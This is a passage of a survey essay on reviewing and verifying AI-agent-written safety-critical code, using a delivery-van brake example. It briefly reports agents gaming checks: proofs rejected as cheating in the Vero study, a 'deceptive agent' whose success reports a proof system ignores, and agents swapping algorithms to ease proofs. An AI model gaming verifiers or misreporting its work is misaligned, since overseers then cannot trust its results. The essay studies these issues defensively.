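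Developers may want such help most when they are least able to check it. Aealsteinsson, in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, found that developers generally preferred to start from an AI's review, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that developers may approve an automatically written description of a change because it looks authoritative. If the description links the change to the wrong issue, the system may assign a reviewer with the wrong expertise. As a precaution for the van, the reviewer could write down their own findings before seeing the agent's.

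In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) asked 17 practitioners what makes an agent's multi-file changes hard to review. The participants wrote 64 notes, sorted them into groups and voted on which groups were easy, annoying or dangerous. Trust received 12 of the 17 "dangerous" votes, and lack of control the other five. A human colleague can explain a choice, and reviewers learn where that colleague tends to make mistakes. An agent presents every part of a change with the same confidence, so reviewers cannot tell which parts need the most attention. They lack what Heander and colleagues call trust calibration, the ability to match the effort spent on each part of a change to its risk.

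Seven of the participants returned to help design a review tool. It presents a change first as an overview, then file by file, and then in the smallest pieces that make sense together. It treats lines that the project has rarely changed as riskier, and it includes a verdict from an AI judge. In a follow-up survey of 43 practitioners, 63 per cent expected the tool to reduce their review effort. They had only watched an animation of it, however, and about a third had attended the earlier workshops. (Heander and colleagues discarded another 54 replies that appeared to come from language models.)

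The study records what reviewers find difficult and what they would like, not whether they catch more faults. In the van, a cap function that had not changed for years would get a high risk mark, which might lead the reviewer to the right file. But the fault is a branch the agent never wrote, so the tool has no line to mark.

### The hours needed to read 10,000 lines

Agents also increase the amount of code to review. The time needed is

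review hours = changed lines × number of readers / lines read per hour.

The reading rates in this table are assumptions, because the right rate depends on the code. *The End of Code Review* reports that developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 per cent of their working hours on review, or four to six hours of a 40-hour week.

| Assumed lines per hour | Hours for one person to read 10,000 lines | Weeks at four to six hours a week |
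|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 17 to 25 |
| 200 | 50 | 8 to 13 |
| 400 | 25 | 4 to 6 |

AI-written code may take longer to review. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that reviewers exchanged 11.8 per cent more rounds of comments when AI had written the code. If reading time rose in proportion, 50 hours of reading would become about 56.

If an agent writes 10,000 lines a week and one reviewer still has five hours to check them, the reviewer must read 2,000 lines an hour, or one every 1.8 seconds. That leaves no time to ask what happens when a load signal disappears. *The End of Code Review* predicts that reviewers in this position will approve whatever looks right and passes the tests.

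Research on human review gives some support for that prediction. Yang and colleagues cite findings that people review larger changes less effectively and that a smaller proportion of their comments on them are useful. They also cite evidence that people have much more trouble finding a defect when they must reason about code outside the part they are reading. *CRJudgeBench* (2026) warns that the volume of agent-written code can overwhelm reviewers and make their work less reliable. A maker could time its own reviewers on code with seeded faults to find out how fast they can read before they start missing faults.

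Limited review capacity is a problem for a whole codebase but a much smaller one for its safety-critical core. The median change in Yang and colleagues' open-source sample was 189 lines, which a reviewer could read in about an hour at 200 lines an hour. At that rate, ten reviewers with five hours each could read all 10,000 lines. A van maker could therefore keep full human review of the braking functions by limiting how often agents change them.

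### Automated reviewers in place of people

Yang and colleagues gave each review agent a copy of the project from before the bug was fixed and did not tell it that the change contained a bug. An agent succeeded if its top five findings included the known bug. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 71.9 per cent of the open-source tasks, and each task took about ten minutes and cost about three dollars on average. An agent running a model from five months earlier succeeded in 47.7 per cent.

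The best agent found 64.2 per cent of the bugs that people discovered only after accepting the change. These bugs had already got past whatever review the project had, which is a strong reason to add an automated reviewer. The agent also found 79.6 per cent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before acceptance, so a project that replaced its reviewers with this agent would have missed about a fifth of those bugs.

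Review agents performed up to 25.5 per cent worse on 800 tasks from two large company codebases than on open-source tasks. One reason is that only 22.8 per cent of the company bugs were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46.1 per cent of the open-source bugs. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of detection were 2.6 times as high for bugs visible in the changed lines, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of finding a bug that requires looking elsewhere would have a 72 per cent chance of finding a similar but visible one. Each standard deviation increase in the logarithm of the change's size multiplied the odds by 0.59, which would lower that 72 per cent chance to 60 per cent. Misleading descriptions or comments can also sway automated review, because agents sometimes trust them.

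*CRJudgeBench* gives a much lower figure, reporting that existing review agents together find only about 40 per cent of the issues that people identify, and that they raise many false alarms. The two results do not contradict each other, because the tasks and models differ. Any detection rate for automated review also goes out of date soon, because models are improving quickly.

A reviewer that rejected every change would miss no bugs, so false alarms matter too. An earlier study reported that AI reviewers rejected far more correct programs when asked to explain and fix the code as well as judge it. Farrag (2026) repeated the study in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* Farrag's reviewers rejected 20.3 per cent of the programs labelled correct, compared with an average of 60.7 per cent in the original results under the same scoring. But some programs labelled correct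 were faulty, because the original verification code had never run the checks in one of the benchmarks. Farrag audited the labels, but counterexamples later exposed defects in 79 programs that had passed the audit.

With the labels corrected, the AI reviewers wrongly rejected 5.9 per cent of correct programs when they had to explain and fix faults, and 3.7 per cent when they gave only a verdict. Many of the apparent false alarms had been correct rejections of mislabelled programs. For 100 submissions, 10 of them faulty, Farrag estimates that the fuller review adds about two false rejections and produces about nine fixes that pass the tests. The fixes seem worth the extra false rejections, provided someone checks them against more than the same tests.

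Automated reviewers have more trouble with faults that depend on knowledge of the application. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of five Python functions. One function should have marked aircraft maintenance as due when either flight hours or flight cycles reached a limit, but it waited for both. AI reviewers' detection rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending largely on whether they could infer the rule from the code. A panel of four models from three families showed the same spread. Five functions are too few to establish a general rate. The van's fault also depends on knowledge of the application, because the code does not show how much pressure is safe when the load is unknown.

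*The End of Code Review* itself calls for a controlled comparison of agents and people on changes with known defects, because without one, claims that either is superior "rest on proxy evidence". Yang and colleagues supply part of that comparison, but their tasks date from 2015 to 2026, so many of the bugs predate coding agents. An agent that finds people's mistakes may still miss those of another agent that shares its blind spots.

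### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran the best-known experiment on shared mistakes, which involved only human programmers. They tested the assumption behind majority voting, that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They suspected that people solving a hard problem make similar mistakes even when they work alone.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, wrote the same program. The program had to read simulated radar reflections, test them against 15 conditions, and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. An earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in the specification, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it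 before this one. The students could use any reference book but could not discuss the project with one another. They emailed their questions, and everyone received the answer if a question revealed a general flaw in the specification.

Each student had 15 worked examples for debugging, and the finished program then had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers used a different set of 200 for each program so that these tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on the same million random inputs. A program failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

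Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests, and the other four were right on more than 99 per cent. But on some inputs, eight versions failed at once. To see how unlikely that would be by chance, suppose every version had failed on 1 per cent of the tests, which is worse than any of them did. If the failures were independent, the expected number of tests on which exactly eight versions failed would be

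1,000,000 × C(27, 8) × 0.01⁸ × 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 0.0002,

where C(27, 8) is the number of ways to choose eight versions from 27. Someone would have to repeat the whole experiment about 5,000 times to expect one such test.

In a questionnaire, the students largely agreed on which parts of the problem were hardest, which helps explain the result. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the joint failures partly to shared readings of ambiguous specifications and similar design strategies. Supporters of majority voting criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. Most of the students had only a few months' work experience in computing, which is a fair limitation. Still, the experiment shows that keeping programmers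 apart is not enough to make their errors independent.

### Shared errors among agents and language models

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with agents instead of students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. The same few kinds of bug recurred across different agents and languages, and most came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

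Majority voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. Ron and colleagues reasonably conclude that the technique is useful, but it would have been far more effective if the versions had failed independently. The 48 versions form 1,128 pairs, so the 115 joint failures expected under independence amount to about 0.1 per pair. A group of three contains three pairs and would therefore fail about 0.3 times in a million tests, while the actual average was more than 400 times higher.

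Studies of language models outside programming also find shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. This happened substantially more often among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. A maker that upgrades both its coding agent and its reviewing agent may therefore get fewer errors overall, but a larger share of the remaining errors could be common to both agents.

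*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Typical values among human forecasters are 0.1 to 0.3. If three forecasters make errors of equal size with correlation *r*, averaging their forecasts leaves

(1 + 2r) / 3

of the error variance of a single forecaster. That is 85 per cent for a correlation of 0.77 and 47 per cent for a correlation of 0.2, compared with 33 per cent for independent errors. Forecasting is very different from reviewing code, so these percentages do not carry over to review. They do show that using models from three companies can provide much less diversity than the number suggests.

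These results weaken the case for a proposal in *The End of Code Review* to guard against missed defects by having several agents review a change and requiring them to agree. Agreement is good evidence only if the agents would miss different defects. Butler and Finelli add, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that an engineer's belief that two versions are different enough is too weak a basis for assuming independence. Knight and Leveson's results with students show that independence cannot simply be assumed between human reviewers either.

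### The case for leaving the code unread

Robert C. Martin, author of the programming book *Clean Code*, announced on 23 July 2026, in a post Seemann quotes at length, that he had stopped reading his agents' code because this was the only way to benefit from their productivity. He placed the agents under what he called "extreme constraints", including unit tests, coverage measurements, quality metrics and mutation testing, in which a tool makes small deliberate changes to the code and checks that the tests fail. He said this gave him "very high confidence" in the result.

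This method has advantages over a hurried reader because it runs every check in full on every change and uses mutation testing to measure whether the tests can detect faults. But a mutation tool can alter only existing code, so it would probably not reveal that the van's tests never cut the load signal.

According to Goldsmith (2026), in *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code*, Martin wrote on 19 August that controlling the agents was hard, focused work even though he barely looked at the code. By mid-September he was giving up much of the testing apparatus he had used to constrain them, though he was not returning to reading code. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, quotes him as saying the agents had improved so much that "the need for my harness was obviated". Fowler, another well-known writer on software design, had found Martin's posts on the subject "frustratingly light on detail".

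Martin's experience may be a good guide for software whose errors are easy to fix. It would be weak evidence in a safety case, because in his posts he reports confidence but doesn't count the faults that escaped. Loosening the constraints also removes evidence. A brake maker that neither reads the code nor tests it heavily has to rely on the agent's record, which takes many thousands of checked changes to establish.

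Seemann argues more carefully. He first responded to Martin's post by asking how anyone could know that unread code was correct. He then reflected that reading code had never been foolproof, and that human programmers also fail to write tests for cases they haven't thought of. He concludes that a process run by agents only has to be better than the human one, not perfect. He does not claim that agents have reached that point, but he sees no inherent barrier to it.

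This is a good answer to anyone who treats a reviewer's signature as proof. It also makes the dispute depend on comparing escape rates, and the human rate is the one these experiments measure least well. Others in the industry share Seemann's doubts. Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026), a report on a retreat for senior technologists, urges engineers to rethink the assumption that manual review guarantees quality. The participants repeatedly raised the need for accountability but could not agree on who should be accountable.

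Seemann expects courts to settle that question by looking at who approved the release. He writes that a judge cannot send a language model to prison but can sentence the person who signed off. *The End of Code Review* also keeps human approval for high-risk changes and for regulated code where a named person must bear legal responsibility. The van's cap function would fall into that category, so even the strongest published case against code review would still have a person approve it, though that person might see only a summary of the agents' findings.

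### From students and web software to certified products

Experiments like these can show that a cause has an effect. Iannone and colleagues controlled the labels, so they could see people change their choices when only the stated author changed. Knight and Leveson ran every program on the same inputs, so they could show that failures coincided. Neither experiment can establish how many faults would go undetected in a particular company's brake software.

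One reason for caution is that 111 of Iannone and colleagues' 125 participants were students, and the other 14 were professionals who worked for consultancies. An experienced brake engineer would probably notice a missing sensor check more often than a student. But experience may protect less against automation bias, particularly if the engineer has watched an agent get hundreds of changes right.

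Short experimental tasks also differ from everyday review. Participants in Iannone and colleagues' experiment knew that every example involved a security flaw, and they had up to 19 minutes for each. At work, a reviewer under deadline pressure may check dozens of safe code changes before reaching a dangerous one. An afternoon's experiment cannot measure how well reviewers stay attentive over months of such work.

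The software also differs. Yang and colleagues' open-source tasks used Python, Rust, C#, Java and JavaScript or TypeScript, while much brake software is written in C and can fail because of timing or a faulty sensor. Certified projects also apply static analysis and structured testing, which may remove the easier faults before review and so lower the share that reviewers find. But reviewers in these projects can check the code against detailed requirements and checklists, which should help. Detection rates in a certified project could therefore be higher or lower than in these experiments.

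The finding on shared errors should transfer best to safety-critical software. The missile program resembles embedded control software because it turns sensor readings into a decision. Students and agents, tested on it four decades apart, both made shared errors. The cause, a specification that several readers misunderstand in the same way, can arise in any project. The detection percentages transfer much less well, so a brake maker should not use Yang and colleagues' 71.9 per cent in its own escape calculation.

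## Tests of agent-written safety-critical code

Most studies of agent-written code measure only whether it follows coding rules, passes tests, or can be proved to meet a written specification. A good result on one of these measures is weak evidence of a good result on the others. For example, a brake controller's code can follow every rule in a coding standard and still fail its tests. It can also pass its tests and still brake too weakly on the road in a condition nobody tested.

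### Coding rules at a car supplier

The study closest to real safety-critical work is *Generation and Verification*, from the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO and Amazon Web Services. Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) built a coding assistant for AUMOVIO's engineers, scored it on functions from the company's production code, and then let nine developers use it at work.

The assistant has three tools. "Generate" writes a function from its interface, documentation and linked requirements, "edit" changes existing code, and "verify" checks code against a set of rules. In most coding assistants, the agent decides when to run a check. Here, developers can also run "verify" themselves on any code, including their own. Zinovyeva and colleagues argue that the model that wrote a function is poorly suited to judge whether the function needs checking. The check is still optional, so a developer in a hurry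 can skip it, and so can the agent. A maker that wanted to cite "verify" in a safety case would have to run it automatically on every change.

The team wrote 231 rules inspired by MISRA and AUTOSAR, two families of automotive guidelines, and reviewed them with AUMOVIO's engineers. The coding rules cover matters such as checking a pointer before using it, and the architecture rules cover how modules may depend on one another. The automatic checkers only match patterns in the text of the code, so the team left out any rule that requires following data through the program. The team therefore describes the results as conformance to patterns, not compliance with either standard.

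The test set contained 822 functions held back from training, 574 in C and 248 in C++. All the models received the rules and context in the prompt, and some also had further training ("fine-tuning") on AUMOVIO's code. The table gives the average number of violations per function.

| Author of the code | C, coding | C, architecture | C++, coding | C++, architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, prompted | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
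| Qwen3 32B, fine-tuned | 1.31 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 32B, fine-tuned without near-duplicates | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |
| Amazon Nova Pro, prompted | 1.63 | 1.48 | 2.88 | 0.24 |
| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

In C, every model had fewer violations than the engineers whose code AUMOVIO ships in vehicles, but Zinovyeva and colleagues do not conclude that the models write better C. The generated functions check every pointer and array bound themselves. Engineers often omit such a check because the calling function already guarantees the condition, but the checker cannot take the calling function into account and counts a violation. The repeated checks also use memory and make timing harder to analyse. In C++, where the rules depend more on the company's own conventions, the engineers had the fewest coding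 violations.

The comparison also favoured the models because they were given the rules later used to score the code, whereas the engineers had written their functions before the assistant existed.

The study did not measure whether the generated functions worked, or report whether they compiled, passed unit tests or satisfied the requirements in their prompts. In the delivery van example, a pressure-cap function could pass all the pattern checks but keep using the last load reading indefinitely after the signal had failed. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the violation counts may not apply to current agents, although the reason the checkers favoured generated C would still apply.

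In the two-week pilot, nine volunteers used the assistant on their own production tasks and then answered a survey. They rated the experience 3.89 out of 5 on average, but four used the assistant daily and four only rarely. One said its code always followed the rules, and five said it did most of the time. Six of the eight who stated a preference chose the prompted models over the fine-tuned ones, probably because some prompted models answered in under half a minute, while the fine-tuned ones took about a minute and a half.

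Zinovyeva and colleagues report that "verify" was the most-used tool, but it received only four of ten selections, against three for each of the other two. More usefully, they found that developers also ran it on code that people had written. The team did not log how often anyone used each tool or whether any generated code reached the product. The pilot is therefore evidence that some automotive engineers want a check they control, but it does not show that the check reduces the number of faults that go undetected. Zinovyeva and colleagues say that qualified engineers must review everything the assistant produces.

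### MISRA violations and what an analyser can fix

An earlier test used a commercial analyser instead of text patterns. In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, Umer (2025) asked five free chatbots for C++ code that calculates checksums and is "100% compliant" with MISRA C++. None of them produced fully compliant code.

| Chatbot | Lines of code | MISRA C++ violations | Compiled? |
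|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 60 | 13 | No |
| ChatGPT | 69 | 18 | Yes |
| Copilot | 68 | 25 | Yes, with warnings |
| Gemini | 65 | 32 | Yes |
| Meta AI | 52 | 67 | Yes, with warnings |

The code with the fewest violations did not compile, so a violation count is a poor measure of whether software works. The totals can also overstate how widespread the problems are. Twelve of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from one line of sample data, and only one was in the checksum algorithms. ChatGPT fixed that one when Umer quoted the rule to it.

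This is an early result about unaided models, based on one prompt and one answer per chatbot. A current agent can run the analyser itself and fix what it finds before anyone sees the code, so rule violations are probably among the easier faults to remove without a person.

An agent can follow an analyser too faithfully. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested three models that received warnings from security analysers. When a task required behaviour that a rule flagged, the models tended to obey the rule and break the program, even if the prompt told them to put the specification first. There were exceptions. For example, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash often kept the required behaviour under one rule. The analysers also flagged only about 5 per cent of the insecure programs in one benchmark. A team that rewards an agent for a clean analysis report could therefore lose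 required behaviour and still have most of the original faults.

### Firmware that compiles and still fails

Passing tests is a better sign that software works than following rules. In *EmbedGym*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) created 598 programming tasks for small microcontrollers connected to sensors, motors, displays and radios. They tested agents using eight current models on each task, in a simulator that runs the same program file an engineer would load onto a real board. Hidden tests then changed the inputs and checked what the simulated hardware did.

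| Information available to the agent | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Compiler messages | 79.9% |
| Compiler messages and the program's own printed output | 80.8% |
| The above, plus control over the inputs and a view of the hardware's state | 89.1% |

When agents had only compiler messages to work from, 99.7 per cent of their programs compiled, but about a fifth of those failed when they ran. Letting agents read the programs' output barely helped, fixing 7.1 per cent of the tasks but breaking 6.1 per cent that had passed before.

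In one example, the agent had to switch a light sensor back and forth between ultraviolet and ordinary light. It set the wrong control bit, so the sensor never measured ultraviolet and the program printed a reading of zero. A working sensor would also read zero indoors, so the output looked right. When the agent could control the inputs, it simulated a strong ultraviolet source, still saw zero, and found the mistake. The van's fault is similarly hard to notice because a frozen load reading looks exactly like a correct reading of a load that has not changed.

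With full access to the simulator, the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, passed 98.2 per cent of the tasks. About one program in 55 was faulty, which is far too many for an ASIL D function if no other check catches them.

More access to testing would not have prevented most of the remaining failures. Zhao and colleagues examined 501 of them and found that the agent had varied the inputs in 96.8 per cent. In 43.1 per cent, the agent overlooked a fault that was visible in its own test output. In another 34.9 per cent, it tried only normal inputs and never the case that failed. Another person or agent reading the test output could have caught the first group. Catching the second group requires someone to think of the abnormal case, which is what DO-178C's robustness tests are for.

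Zhao and colleagues also loaded 60 of the programs onto real boards, and the result matched the simulator for 59. The other was a compass program that did not read all three axes. In the simulator the reading froze, as the chip's datasheet specifies, but the board carried a cheaper copy of the chip that did not freeze, so the faulty program seemed to work. A maker who tested only on that board would have approved a program that fails with the genuine chip.

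Agents also did most of the work of building the benchmark, with human checks at two points. People approved each component's specification at the start and confirmed the reference program on a real board at the end. For a sample of 26 tasks, these checks took 4.6 minutes of human time per task. The expert settled 61 design questions during the specification reviews for those tasks, which suggests that even short reviews can be worthwhile. Between the two checks, the agents found many of their own mistakes, including tests that had accepted stale outputs. This is an example of keeping human checkpoints at requirements and release while dropping those in between, though a mistake here would spoil a benchmark rather than injure anyone.

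### Interlocks and timeouts

*Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco et al., 2026) used only five tasks, but these are closer to industrial control. In one, the agent programs the controller for a pressure vessel with a door. The vent must stay open until the controller has received valid readings from both the pressure and door sensors. An open door must override everything else, and the compressor must never run while the vent is open. Another task requires a pump to shut off if no valid level reading has arrived for one second.

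Agents wrote and ran their own tests, then submitted their code once to a hidden set of tests. GPT-5.4 passed in 14 of its 15 runs, but with so few runs, its true pass rate could plausibly be from 70 to 99 per cent. GPT-5.4-mini passed in eight of 15 runs when it could test its own work and ten of 15 when it could not. These results don't suggest that self-testing helped, though the difference is too small to show that it did harm. García-Carrasco and colleagues warn of "false greens", where an agent's tests pass because they check the obvious thresholds but not the timeout.

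Both benchmarks test agents only on requirements stated in the task description. García-Carrasco and colleagues required every hidden check to trace back to a sentence in the description, and Zhao and colleagues repaired any task whose tests enforced something the description left out. The one-second timeout was in the agent's instructions, whereas in the van, nobody had written down what should happen when the load signal failed. These pass rates therefore show how well agents implement complete requirements, but give almost no information about how often an agent notices that a requirement is incomplete. A maker could measure that by deleting one safety condition from each task description and counting how often the agent asks about it.

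### Tests that repeat the code's mistakes

If agents write the tests as well as the code, the tests have to fail when the code is wrong. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) measured how often LLM-written tests do. The researchers put faults into 145 past changes to three Python libraries, keeping only faults that the library's existing tests missed but some test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, then wrote tests from the faulty code without seeing the correct version.

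| What the test did | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed on the faulty code and passed on the correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passed on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Failed on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Only the tests in the first row found the fault. Those in the second row locked it in by treating the wrong behaviour as correct, and they were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common. Every test in the table ran the changed lines it was meant to cover, so a coverage report would have counted all of them as a success. (The fault was sometimes elsewhere in the same function or class.)

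Ordinary test-writing tools would make this worse because they keep a test only if it passes on the current code, and so discard the tests that found the fault. Charoosaei and colleagues kept those tests to count them.

A locked-in fault is also hard to remove later. Charoosaei and colleagues followed the harmful tests through later changes to each library and found that 83 to 91 per cent still locked in their fault at the end. The libraries' own tests caught 6 to 36 per cent of those faults during those changes. In the van, an equivalent test would assert that the cap stays the same when no load reading arrives. If an engineer later added the missing branch, that test would fail, and the correction would look like a new fault.

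A stronger model would probably do better, but the main cause is that the model had only the code to work from. Ma (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, wrote out the requirement behind each of ten real bugs in a Java library and asked five models what the correct results should be. Their answers agreed more closely with the requirement than with the software's actual behaviour. The sample is small and the models are older, but the result is consistent with Konstantinou and colleagues' finding that AI-written tests catch more faults when the model has not seen the faulty code. The agent that writes the tests should therefore work from the approved requirement.

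Tests can also reach high coverage and all pass when the code has few faults left to find. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026), a model wrote 265 tests that covered all 47 instructions of an interpreter (a program that runs other programs), and every test passed. A further 98.2 million automatically generated inputs caused no crash. The core of the project already had machine-checked proofs, so the tests may have passed because the program was correct, even if they were too weak to catch faults. Putting known faults into the interpreter would show whether the tests can detect them.

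### How an agent can prove its own code

An agent's claim that it has finished and checked its work is weaker evidence than any of these tests. In the firmware tasks, agents often missed faults visible in their own test output.

A formal proof avoids relying on the agent's word. For the van's cap function, the process would go like this:

1. People approve a specification in mathematical notation, for example that for every load from empty to the legal maximum, the cap allows enough pressure for an emergency stop.
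2. A tool translates the code and the specification into the language of a proof assistant, where "this code meets this specification" becomes a theorem.
3. The agent writes a proof. If the code contains a loop, it usually has to find an invariant, a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats.
4. A small program called the kernel checks every step of the proof and either accepts or rejects it.
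5. If the kernel rejects the proof, the agent receives the error messages and tries again.

A careless or even deceptive agent cannot get a false theorem accepted if it cannot change the theorem or add its own assumptions. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that freezes the text of the theorem, rejects proofs with gaps, and allows only listed assumptions. The system ignores the agent's reports of success and runs the final check separately.

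These precautions are necessary in practice. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could write the code for whole software projects and prove it correct. The grader rejected some of the strongest agent's proofs as cheating, and these cases made up 14 per cent of the specifications that agent failed to prove.

The maker still has to trust the kernel, the translation and the compiler. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the translation by running 19,555 test cases on both the original programs and their translations. The results always agreed, but the researchers could run this test on only 105 of their 1,007 programs.

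### Current success rates

Agents have become very good at writing the proofs themselves. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) covers some of the hardest existing proofs about systems software. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on a standard set of programs in the verification language Dafny.

| Source | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Serbanuta and colleagues, October | Prove that given Rust code meets a given specification | All 1,325 theorems |
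| Ganguly and colleagues, October | Prove or refute claims about small programs (VERINA benchmark) | All 189 |
| Ganguly and colleagues, October | Prove harder claims about Rust programs in 30 minutes each | 1,054 of 2,000 |
| *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, July | Prove the safety of parts of Rust's standard libraries | All 217 lemmas |
| Breen and colleagues, June | Make Dafny programs pass the verifier | 725 of 782 |
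| Ye and colleagues, August | Write the code and all the proofs for a whole project | 27 of 43 projects |

The 1,054 proofs understate the success rate on the harder claims, because the system that generated those claims also produced deliberately false ones.

When the VeriContest benchmark appeared in May 2026, the best model proved 13.95 per cent of its problems in a single attempt. By October, Serbanuta and colleagues had used Claude Opus 5.5 to prove all of them, at a median cost of $1.20 and 3.4 minutes per proof. The two results are not directly comparable, because the team used their own company's prover and allowed repeated attempts. But when they tried the benchmark's original procedure on the 50 problems with the longest proofs, Opus 5.5 failed only one, so much of the gain probably came from the model. Verified systems used to take person-years of proof work, but at a few dollars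 per proof, a maker could afford to prove a function again after every change.

The best agent in Ye and colleagues' study, running GPT-5.5, proved 87.3 per cent of the individual specifications but finished only 27 of the 43 projects. Most of the unfinished projects depended on properties that hold across many functions, which the agent had to discover before it could prove anything else. Newer models may have closed some of this gap since August.

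Most of these programs are also simpler than a brake controller in that they have no deadlines. *P³* (2026) notes that agents sometimes meet a specification with code that is too slow to use. Ye and colleagues found agents replacing an efficient algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to prove. Both kinds of code meet their specifications. In the van, a cap that arrives after the wheel has locked is a failure, so the maker would have to include the deadline in the specification or analyse the timing separately.

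### Writing the specification

Now that proofs are so easy to produce, the main work left for people is deciding what to prove. On VeriContest in May, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 92 per cent of the problems but a correct specification for only 48 per cent. Current models would surely score higher, but the perfect score in October relied on expert-reviewed specifications, and Ye and colleagues reviewed all of theirs by hand.

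Agents can help review specifications. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code violated it, and this exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. The method finds contradictions, but it cannot detect when a consistent specification is wrong or incomplete.

An automatic check that takes under ten milliseconds can also catch proofs that have little to do with the approved specification. Vempaty and colleagues reject any proof whose stated result uses none of the specification's definitions. In an early version of their own system, about 27 per cent of the components that had passed the verifier failed this check. Some of those components may have been sound, since a result can be meaningful without using those definitions, but a person would want to review them before relying on them.

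Suppliers already sell formal proof of AI-written code. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* says in its headline that no one should trust AI to write their code, and states that the company's product, GNAT Foundry, "proves every line". This is the vendor's claim, not a measured result. The product uses SPARK, a restricted form of Ada designed for proof. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) explains that a SPARK proof can have three strengths. It can show that the program never reads a variable before giving it a value, that it cannot fail at run time from errors such as overflow, or that it does what its specification requires. A buyer should ask which of these the product proves for each function.

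The van's faulty code could pass at all three strengths because the old load reading is a valid number and the specification did not cover a lost signal.

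## Interviews, surveys and records of use

Benchmarks measure what agents can do, but not how much human checking engineers give up when they use agents. Interviews and surveys provide engineers' own accounts of this. Usage logs and public code repositories record part of what people do, though almost all of these records come from software that isn't safety-critical.

### Ten engineers on agents in embedded work

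Sun and Staron still provide the most detailed account from embedded development. Their ten participants worked for a communications company, an electronics company, a machinery company and a small maker of energy controls. All were already involved in their employers' work with generative AI, so they may have been keener on it than their colleagues. They discussed current practice in focus groups, then used an online polling tool to brainstorm about the next five years. Sun and Staron sorted the results into 11 emerging practices and 14 challenges.

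| Theme | Practices | Challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow | Chains of agents; code and documents laid out for AI to read; compiler feedback to the agent; AI-written tests | No established way to certify agents' output; little incentive to experiment; developers' fears; missing skills |
| Governance | Shared prompts under version control; human supervision; licence and compliance checks; records of prompts and models | Unclear ownership of code; varying output; no reliable versioning of prompts and models; traceability over long product lives; dependence on vendors |
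| Adoption | Training; a standard interface between agents and tools; internal experiments | Unsettled regulation; demands for auditability; uneven adoption; isolated departments; leaders' ambitions without local support |

The "certification gap" most directly affects checkpoints. An engineer at the electronics company said that agentic systems need certification, but "it's unclear how to do that when models keep changing". But under the car standard's tool rules, a maker does not have to qualify an agent if people reliably check all of its output. The gap is therefore a bigger obstacle for makers that want to stop checking than for those that continue.

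Another worry was that nobody can archive a model as they would a compiler. "We can check in the compiler from ten years ago, but not the LLM," one participant said. A car maker that has the old compiler and source code can rebuild a program exactly, change one line and know that nothing else has changed. But a vendor can alter or withdraw a hosted model at any time. Some participants now save every prompt they use for production code. Sun and Staron suggest that reproducibility may have to mean equivalent function under fixed constraints rather than identical output.

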